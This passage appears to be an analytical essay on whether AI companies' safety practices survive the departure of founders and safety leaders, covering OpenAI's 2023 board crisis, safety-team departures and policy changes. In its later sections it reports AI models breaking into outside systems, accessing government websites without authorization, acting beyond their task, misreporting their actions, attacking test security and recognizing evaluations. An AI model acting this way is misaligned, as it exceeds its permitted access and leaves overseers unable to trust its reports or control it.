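His counts don't fit the second claim as he words it. Of the 36 religious groups whose leader was captured or killed, 16 ended (44 percent), compared with 23 of 36 nationalist groups (64 percent). The "almost five" is probably an interaction term, the factor by which losing a leader changes the ratio between the two groups' hazards. Before losing a leader, a religious group has 0.23 times the hazard of a nationalist one, and multiplying that by nearly five gives slightly more than 1. Religious groups that lost a leader would then be about as likely to end as nationalist groups that lost one.

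Jordan found the opposite in her data, where religious groups collapsed less often if they had lost a leader. But her figures are again raw shares, so Price's result deserves more weight. A mission-driven AI company might similarly be more careful than its rivals while its founder is there to say what the mission demands, and about as careful as they are once the founder is gone.

### Four companies compared

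The predictors give conflicting answers for the companies that train the most capable models.

| Company | Age in 2026 | Staff | Founder in charge | Deputy or successor | Written safety process, with year of first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | Thousands | Yes | Has a president, who is also a co-founder | Preparedness Framework, 2023 |
| Anthropic | 5 | Thousands | Yes | Has a president, who is also a co-founder | Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 |
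| Google DeepMind | 16 (Google is 28) | Thousands (Google has more than 100,000) | Yes, though not of Google | Google can appoint a successor | Frontier Safety Framework, 2024 |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 3 (SpaceX is 24) | Part of SpaceX, which has more than 10,000 | Yes | SpaceX has a president | Risk Management Framework, 2025 |

Anthropic and SpaceXAI are under ten years old, the age range in which Jordan found militant groups most fragile. OpenAI has only just passed ten years. All four organizations are far larger than the 500 members above which Jordan's groups rarely collapsed, so age and size give conflicting predictions for the younger companies. Price found that size makes no difference, which would remove the conflict, but he studied few very large groups and no companies.

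An AI company can be large while it is still young, because money lets it hire very quickly. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, half of its employees have been there for less than a year and three-quarters for less than two. It may have as many people as a forty-year-old manufacturer, but far fewer who remember why a rule exists. Growth on that scale forces a company to write rules, as Jordan's theory predicts, but most of the people applying them learned them recently.

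Age and size are both proxies for bureaucratization, so when they disagree, it makes sense to look at bureaucratization directly. All four companies have a written safety process, so having one doesn't distinguish them. It would be more useful to know whether someone other than its author has run the process, whether it has ever delayed a release that the company's leaders wanted, and who can grant an exception, but outsiders can seldom see any of this.

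A parent company complicates the comparison further. Google has replaced its chief executive more than once, and its procedures for filling senior posts are much older than its AI laboratory's safety framework. That should make it easier to appoint a new head of Google DeepMind, but the new head might not have the same standing with researchers or want the same safety tests.

Having a founder in charge is also an ambiguous predictor of continuity. Price found that militant groups with a founder still in power were less likely to end, so a founder may strengthen an organization while they stay. But a company still led by its founder hasn't yet had to show that authority belongs to the office rather than the founder. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have never replaced their original leaders. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days.

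A president can run a company while its leader is ill and may be a natural successor, but the title doesn't guarantee the top job. If the president is a co-founder, a handover could go smoothly because the staff already trust both people. In Weber's terms, authority would then have passed from one admired person to another, and the company would still have to attach that authority to the office rather than the person later.

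### Old companies with new safety offices

A company's safety work can be much younger than the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework is two years old, while the laboratory is sixteen and Google is twenty-eight. If routines take years to settle, the relevant starting date for safety is when the company began its current kind of testing.

Stinchcombe's reasons why new organizations fail can also apply to a new office inside an old company. Its staff are still learning their roles and may not have worked together before. Other departments don't know when they must consult it, or what will happen if they don't. The company's age helps in some ways, since the office inherits a payroll, lawyers and a hiring process. But age can also make the office's work harder. An established product department has years of practice at getting its releases approved, and a new safety office has to persuade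 it to accept an extra step.

Reorganization can undo some of the resilience an office gains with age. Suppose a company has tested models for eight years, then moves its testers into the research department, changes who receives their reports and appoints a new head. The testers may be the same people, but the office's authority is new. If the new head leaves, the office may cope more like a one-year-old office than an eight-year-old one.

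### Careful and hasty routines

Bureaucracy preserves an organization's routines, and those routines may not be cautious. Weber saw large companies as model bureaucracies and thought their management depended above all on speed. A release schedule can be as bureaucratic as a safety test, with fixed deadlines, responsible officials and files. If a company routinely gives testers four days with each model, its bureaucracy will help that practice survive a change of leader.

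Inertia can then work against a careful newcomer. A new head of safety at that company might ask for three weeks for safety work when sales staff have already promised customers a launch date, engineers have moved on to the next model, and managers' bonuses depend on the schedule. The request can fail even if nobody opposes safety. More bureaucracy would make a company's level of caution harder to raise as well as to lower.

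Weber saw a further danger in bureaucracy's impersonality. Because officials serve the office and not a particular master, the apparatus will work for anyone who gains control of it. He wrote that an occupying army needs to replace only the top officials. A new chief executive could similarly keep an AI company's safety staff, tests and reports, but respond to a bad result with a warning label instead of a delay. Weber also noted that usually only the people at the very top, not ordinary officials, can stop the apparatus.

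Bureaucratic rules can also get in the way of handling a case according to its particular features, as Weber acknowledged. A new AI model may have a dangerous ability that no existing test measures. Staff who follow the procedure exactly could approve it, while an experienced head of safety might notice something odd and ask for another month. When that person leaves, a bureaucracy can keep running the tests, but it is much less likely to retain the judgment needed to recognize when they aren't enough.

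Outside support may determine which routines survive a leader's departure. Customers and investors notice at once and complain when a company misses a release date, so many people will defend the release schedule. Few outsiders will know if the company quietly shortens a test, so the staff who run it may be the only people defending the longer version.

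## Formal and real authority: the dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. The directors had formal authority, the right to make the decision, but not real authority, the power to make it last. Unlike formal authority, which is set out in a company's documents, real authority often becomes visible only in a dispute.

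OpenAI's founders had worried about giving one person too much control. Altman testified that when Elon Musk wanted control of OpenAI in its early years, the other founders asked him what would happen to it when he died. Altman said Musk had suggested that control might pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). OpenAI stayed under a nonprofit board instead. By 2023 most of its directors were independent, and these directors owned no shares in the company.

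Much of what outsiders know about the dismissal comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he accused its leaders of abandoning the charity's mission. Witnesses gave depositions in 2025, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late and that the judge agreed. The court therefore never decided whose account was right. GeekWire cautions that the exhibits released in January 2026 were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

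### From Friday to Tuesday

The board had six members. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both OpenAI's president and the board's chair. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. All four voted to dismiss Altman. The night before the dismissal, they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. Murati told Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, about the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman was told.

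In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. The directors expected a "seamless transition" and said Brockman would stay on as an executive, but he resigned within hours. So did head of research Jakub Pachocki and a few other researchers.

On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Meanwhile, OpenAI's directors were discussing a merger with Anthropic. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever remembers a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about Anthropic taking over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea, and the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that he couldn't name. According to Lopatto (2026), Toner testified that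 the directors had also discussed making Dario Amodei OpenAI's chief executive.

By Sunday, Murati was working to bring Altman back. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages between them, in which Murati indicated that she had rehired Altman and that D'Angelo knew. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and said it stood by its decision to remove Altman. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

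On Monday, OpenAI employees sent the board a letter threatening to quit and join that team. Within days, more than 750 had signed, out of a workforce that press reports that week put at about 770. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

On Tuesday, Altman negotiated his return while texting Microsoft's executives about who should join the board. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman then proposed a board of D'Angelo, former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Microsoft's president thought Summers was "too risky", but Altman was willing to accept him. That night OpenAI announced the new board and Altman's return as chief executive, though he didn't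 regain his board seat until March 2024.

The old directors formally appointed the new ones, as Taylor later testified. The old board therefore had formal authority throughout, and used it at the end to approve an arrangement that Altman had proposed and Microsoft had helped to shape.

### Conflicting accounts of the reasons

In December 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Altman's proposal for his return had put Taylor in charge of the investigation. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

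WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion and described its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development.

The evidence from the lawsuit does not fit easily with this last finding. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". One section concerned the internal board that reviews new models for safety. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip that review, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Altman rejected the trial testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati's account and hadn't known whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, went through the review.

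WilmerHale could still be right in a narrow sense, because a director can distrust what a chief executive says about safety reviews without thinking that any particular product is dangerous. But a board that can't trust those statements can't oversee the reviews. Board members also need to be told about releases, and Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from social media. Altman described ChatGPT as a "research preview" of existing technology and acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the board about the launch.

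Accounts of Murati's part conflict as well. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from her, and Toner testified that Murati's concerns were a significant factor in the decision to dismiss Altman. Murati told lawyers that her concerns were "completely management related", and afterward she campaigned for Altman's return. According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to make the decision look legitimate before she would stay on as interim chief executive, and didn't see that her own support would have made it look legitimate.

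### Why the dismissal failed

If Altman was indispensable, OpenAI's work should have suffered without him, and the staff should have wanted him back even with a capable replacement and no money at stake. The first resignations are some evidence for this, because they came two days before Microsoft publicly offered anyone a job. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

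But these people's loyalty to Altman doesn't show that OpenAI couldn't build or test models without him. Murati already led research, product and safety. The employees complained in their letter that the board had replaced her "against the best interests of the company", so some of them might have worked under her if she had wanted to stay.

The letter is also partly evidence of how well Altman could organize a response. He discussed with Murati when to send it to the board. McCauley testified that directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A leader who can persuade most of the staff to threaten to leave has real authority, whether or not the work depends on that leader.

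A second explanation is that money reversed the decision. Its two predictions held: employees' threats became more credible once somebody offered to replace the shares they would lose, and the main investor influenced the settlement. Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's team, including matching their pay and unvested shares, would cost roughly $25 billion. That averages about $32 million for each of 770 people, although the real amounts must have varied enormously. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board and gave Altman much more leverage (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

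The offer probably weakened the board in another way. Sutskever recalled executives warning the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. Toner replied, as he remembered it, that letting this happen would be consistent with the mission. A director who believes this can ignore a threat to quit, as long as quitting would stop the work. But if nearly everyone moved to Microsoft, the same people could continue the same research without a nonprofit board overseeing them.

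Money also makes the number of signatures hard to interpret. Suppose an employee has $30 million in unvested shares and doesn't care who runs the company. The shares would keep most of their value if a tenth of the employee's colleagues left, but they might be nearly worthless if nine-tenths did, and the employee would then do better to accept an offer from an employer that will match them. That employee would sign once enough others had, so the fact that more than 90 percent of employees signed doesn't mean that 90 percent were devoted to Altman.

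Sutskever's behavior is harder to explain by money. He held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when he voted to dismiss Altman, according to Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The vote put that money at risk, but he testified that he hadn't been concerned about losing it. He said he changed sides because he feared that the company would be destroyed, and called the reversal "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman day 9* (2026). That explanation is plausible, but it is also more flattering to him than a financial motive would be.

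Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and couldn't block Altman's dismissal. But an OpenAI memo from 2019 describes Microsoft's contractual right to approve major decisions, including any merger, and a Microsoft executive testified that these rights also covered OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. If these rights applied in November 2023 too, the directors could dismiss Altman without consulting Microsoft but needed its approval to merge with Anthropic.

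The third explanation is that the board carried out a workable decision badly. If so, complaints would focus on how the directors acted, and potential supporters would hold back because they had no explanation. A lot of evidence supports this. Murati had less than a day to prepare, and the board hadn't secured her public support. Shear wanted evidence. Nadella said he never got a specific reason and called the episode "amateur city". The employees also objected to "the process" in their letter.

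WilmerHale found that the board had acted in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He hadn't checked Murati's claims with the other people his memo named, and he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal.

Some of the secrecy was deliberate, though. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year and waited until most directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He didn't send Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about his conduct "disappear". The more people the directors consulted, the more likely Altman was to find out before they voted. They could perhaps have avoided this risk by preparing a fuller statement and agreeing on a successor in private, then explaining themselves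 as soon as they had acted.

It is uncertain whether a better explanation would have been enough. Many of the allegations have since become public, and Altman is still chief executive. That is only weak evidence about 2023, because the allegations emerged years later, when no board was trying to dismiss him.

These explanations can all be partly right. The threat of a mass exit was probably decisive, since Sutskever and Toner testified under oath about its effect on the board. Microsoft's offer made that threat more believable. The board's poor preparation left almost nobody to argue its side. The evidence is weakest for the claim that OpenAI's work depended on Altman, because he was not away long enough to test it.

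### The directors who did not come back

Altman returned to his job in less than a week, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats permanently. They were the directors most concerned with catastrophic risk. Toner worked on AI and security policy, and McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Sutskever valued OpenAI's research on controlling extremely powerful AI, although he left the company the following May.

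According to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*, Musk's lawyer asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, why none of the directors he had suggested for OpenAI's board had a safety background. Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing. He also testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them.

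Three directors joined in March 2024. Nadella had suggested one of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation. The other two came from Sony and Instacart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified that she had worried the first replacements lacked their predecessors' safety experience. The board later regained some of that expertise with the addition of Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI safety.

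It is harder to say whether the change of directors made OpenAI less careful. The old board's members were concerned about catastrophic risk, but they had little control over releases and hadn't known about the ChatGPT launch. The new board set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and several committees, which could help directors learn about problems sooner. But directors who know less about AI risk may be less likely to act on a warning.

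OpenAI was under commercial pressure well before the board changed. Murati wrote in her 2022 notes that the company's most-cited goal that year was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman had told employees Microsoft wanted OpenAI to reach this target to justify a further investment. Some of the changes after November 2023 were therefore probably coming anyway, and attributing them all to the new directors would overstate the directors' effect.

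The episode may also have changed what future directors think they can do. The board can still dismiss a chief executive, but directors now know that employees may threaten to leave and an investor may offer to hire them. A chief executive knows this too, and may take the board's objections less seriously. Toner and McCauley still thought the board should hold management to account, and told WilmerHale that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

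### The dismissal that was never completed

Murati and Shear each led OpenAI for about two days. Neither had time to change how the company tested its models or to show whether they wanted to. The five days are good evidence of who could reverse the board's decision, but very weak evidence of how OpenAI would have behaved under a different chief executive.

If Altman's dismissal had stood, several outcomes were possible. If the staff had stayed, Murati or Shear would have run OpenAI under directors who wanted closer oversight, and the company might have become more careful. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, Altman would have led much the same people inside a company that answered to shareholders, and OpenAI's board would have lost authority over most of the people doing the work. If the proposed merger with Anthropic had gone ahead, Anthropic's leaders would have controlled the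 work of both companies.

OpenAI's later record is also not a clean example of what happens when a leader stays. Jones and Olken could use failed assassination attempts as a comparison because the attempts seemed to change little, but the failed attempt to remove Altman led to the replacement of most of the board. The right comparison for a completed dismissal may therefore be a world in which the directors never tried to remove him. Even then, Toner might have lost her seat. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing her with Altman after she published an article that October criticizing OpenAI, and that he had at one point supported her removal.

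## Safety practices after the departure of safety leaders

The directors who lost their seats after November 2023 had overseen OpenAI's safety work from a distance. Over the next three years, several of the people who ran that work also left. Each departure allows a before-and-after comparison, but most of these people chose when to leave, so the comparisons have the selection problem that studies of sudden deaths avoid.

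| Departure | What they ran | Who took over | What happened to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Superalignment: research on controlling AI far more capable than people | John Schulman, a co-founder, who left in August | OpenAI dissolved it and moved its researchers to other teams |
| October 2024: Miles Brundage | AGI Readiness: advice on preparing for very capable AI | Nobody | OpenAI dissolved it and divided its work among other teams |
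| November 2024: Lilian Weng | Safety Systems: tests and safeguards for OpenAI's models | Johannes Heidecke | It carried on |
| July 2026: Johannes Heidecke | Safety Systems | Saachi Jain, at first as interim head | It carried on, under a vice-president for research and safety |
| October 2026: David Robinson | Transparency work on the safety team | Not public | It carried on |

### The promise of computing power

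OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 and announced that it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem the team was working on, over four years. The team needed the computing power to train and test its own models.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got close to that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for the specialized chips that train and run models. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

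How far OpenAI fell short depends on what it had promised. Suppose its capacity in July 2023 was 100 units of computing a year. The pledge could have meant 20 units in each of the four years, or 20 units in total, which is 5 a year. If capacity then tripled to 300 units a year, the team should have received 6.7 percent of it under the first reading and 1.7 percent under the second. A share of 1 to 2 percent clearly falls short of the first but might just satisfy the second. Few people would have understood the announcement in the second sense, though, and Kahn's sources considered the pledge unfulfilled.

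OpenAI refused these requests while Sutskever and Leike still led the team, so their departure can't have caused the shortage of resources. The shortage was more likely one reason they left. Palazzolo reported in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike complained the team had too few resources and too little say over the company's work. Leike said in a statement quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time". Altman thanked him for his work and agreed that OpenAI had more to do.

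The team may also have lost Sutskever's influence in November 2023, well before May 2024. Goldman (2024) noted that he seemed to disappear after Altman was reinstated that month.

The clearest change after the resignations was to the team. Some of its researchers were moved into OpenAI's wider research organization, and others left the company. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, estimated that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

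OpenAI said it had moved the remaining researchers because it didn't want to keep them isolated. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took that argument seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. OpenAI continued to publish research on making its models safer, such as a method announced in December 2024 for training them to reason about safety rules. That work mostly concerned models like those the company was already selling, while the Superalignment team had focused on systems that people might be unable to supervise. OpenAI could have published as many papers as before while neglecting the team's original problem.

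### Two departures in late 2024

Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI. He wanted to work independently and publish more freely, and OpenAI said it supported his decision.

His team mainly produced advice, so outsiders have almost nothing to compare from before and after it was dissolved. Dissolving it could be a serious loss or may have changed very little, depending on whether executives had followed that advice.

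Weng's departure in November was more like an ordinary succession. She had built up the Safety Systems team and said that after almost seven years she wanted to try something new. Stan reports that her successor, Heidecke, had been at OpenAI since 2021. A few weeks later the company published a system card for its new model, o1, describing the model's abilities and the results of its safety tests.

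The time allowed for testing is less reassuring. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to assess new models, compared with the six months they had for GPT-4. Heidecke, by then in charge, told the newspaper that OpenAI struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company said automated tests had made the process more efficient.

Weng's departure may not explain the shorter testing, despite the timing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date that May, when Weng still ran Safety Systems and Sutskever and Leike had not yet resigned. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it had not cut corners.

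Some of the decline therefore came before any of the departures in the table. The testing times are only roughly comparable, since GPT-4 was a bigger advance than GPT-4o and the reports may not cover the same stages of testing. Still, the times suggest that OpenAI was already putting commercial deadlines ahead of the testers' wishes when the original safety leaders were there to object.

### The merger of safety and research

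When Heidecke left in July 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, as vice-president of research and safety. Stan calls the role newly created, but Weng had held almost the same title in her last few months at the company. By Stan's count, the change was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

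A merger like this could help safety work, because safety staff who work closely with researchers may hear about a problem while a model is still in training, when it is easier to fix. But Glaese is now responsible for both research progress and safety. If the two conflict, Glaese may settle the matter before anyone more senior hears the safety team's objection.

Also in July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The timing alone is not a good reason to blame Heidecke's exit, since weaknesses in systems like these usually build up over a long time and involve many teams. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the repairs that followed, including better isolation of the company's training computers, tighter network controls and more monitoring.

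The break-in makes it harder to tell what Heidecke's departure changed, because it gave OpenAI a strong reason to become more careful just as the company lost its head of safety. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer, restarting a major one on August 28. It would probably have done much of this even if Heidecke had stayed.

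More capable models also required more safety work. OpenAI concluded that its new model, Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development and before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it added and tested these safeguards.

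So an increase in published testing after July wouldn't show that the new arrangement was better. OpenAI did publish a lot of testing. About fifty pages of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, cover the model's alignment, meaning whether it does what people intend, and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. The card includes tests by outside organizations, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research.

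The results were mostly encouraging. Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cybersecurity requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks where they could try to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 percent of these tests and Astra in none. These figures suggest that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't show whether Heidecke would have asked for further tests or a longer delay.

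### A launch that OpenAI called off

Continuing to run tests is easier than acting on a bad result. On September 28, about eleven weeks after the news of Heidecke's departure, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the scope of its task and the other whether it reported its actions honestly. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its assignment, without asking permission. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and might have announced it at a conference for software developers the next day.

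Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, called Jain the head of safety systems, without the word "interim". Reports disagree about whether the decision was final. Ray wrote that OpenAI would not release the model, but Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described a delay.

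OpenAI's new head of safety faced a bad result within three months, and the company gave up a launch that was only weeks away. Customers had reason to want the model because OpenAI expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. The decision to give up the launch is the best evidence that one of the company's safety practices survived a change of leader.

But OpenAI made the decision under unusual pressure. A week earlier, it had paused training its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Almost any head of safety might have been able to stop a launch that week.

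It is also unclear who made the decision. Beaumont reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns, and Jain explained the outcome. Altman may have made the decision himself or accepted a recommendation. The case shows that OpenAI could still stop a launch, but it does not show whether Jain has as much influence as Heidecke had.

The next comparable decision is harder to interpret. Seven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that OpenAI reported the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. That resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

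The fault may have been milder this time, or OpenAI may have accepted something it would have rejected in September. An outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests and the threshold OpenAI applied to tell which.

The GPT-6.2 results also show how a safety practice can weaken even when nobody shortens or drops a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so the same test reveals less. Mowshowitz therefore thinks that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, which is a reasonable inference but not a measurement.

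### Robinson and the published record

Robinson's departure became public on October 3. In an essay for The Atlantic, he said his former colleagues worked hard and tried to make good choices. But he argued that the company was rushing from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that a single human mistake can't cause a disaster.

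OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

OpenAI kept publishing its safety tests after the departure of Robinson, who led transparency work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) appeared four days after the news of his departure, though the company had presumably prepared most of it before he left. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on October 26 and repeated the test that tempts a model to attack nearby security systems. The GPT-6.2 card came three weeks later.

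In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI admitted that the models' resistance to misuse had slipped during development, which led it to adjust what the models would refuse. The card also covered misaligned behavior that the UK's AISI had found. OpenAI could have left both out if it had wanted to hide bad news.

The publications show no obvious break after Robinson left. But two months is a short time, and much of the October and November work must have begun while he was still there. His complaint was also about how carefully OpenAI worked, and regular system cards can't settle that, because a company can accurately describe a rushed test.

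### Anthropic's policy changes under its founders

Anthropic's safety commitments changed too, although its founders stayed. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company set out the safeguards a model would need once it reached certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't put those safeguards in place.

In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed one of the policy's security standards so that it no longer covered some thefts by employees who already had access to the systems that process a model. In February 2026 the company dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

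Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan defended the February change in an interview with Time magazine, arguing that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training while its rivals carried on. Anthropic could also point to the new risk reports, which give outsiders information they didn't have before. But a promise to publish reports doesn't limit what a company can do the way a promise to pause does.

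Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned about two weeks before the February revision. But the people with authority over the policy were still in charge, so the loss of a founder can't explain the change. Their presence also wasn't enough to preserve the original promise.

OpenAI loosened its own framework in April 2025, saying it might relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had lost several safety leaders while the other company had kept its founders, yet both made their commitments more dependent on what competitors did. This suggests that competition influenced these changes more than departures did.

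The difference between the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic is not a reliable measure of the effect of losing safety leaders, because Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. If they made Anthropic more careful, the difference would exaggerate the harm to OpenAI. The two companies' policies also started from different promises, so it is hard to say which company moved further.

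### A researcher's account of competition

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He was worried about unsafe development and about people underestimating what AI can do, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He told Mills that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

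Coxon was not in charge of Anthropic's safety work, so his resignation is weak evidence of what happens when a company loses a safety leader. His account of the competition is more useful because he had seen two rival companies from the inside. He also gave up shares in Anthropic to leave, so money probably doesn't explain his criticism. But he is one person, and people who resign in protest are likely to see their former employers more critically than those who stay.

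When Coxon quit Anthropic, though, a senior colleague who stayed agreed with him. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. People who share the same worry can evidently make opposite choices about whether to leave, so the number of resignations is a poor measure of how worried a company's safety staff are.

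The pressure on companies also changes over time. In early 2025 they were racing to release new models, but in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman backed the idea. Safety practices after a departure therefore depend partly on when it happens.

### What outsiders can count

Outsiders can check whether a company publishes evaluations and keeps specific promises. They could also measure how long testers have with each model, but companies seldom publish this, so most figures come from people who talk to journalists.

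*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to check whether AI companies kept their promises. It covers 16 companies that had signed eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Most of the companies signed in 2023. The paper divides the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models internally, lets outsiders test them and reports the results. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

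OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators. The average was 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17 percent in that area, and 11 companies scored zero.

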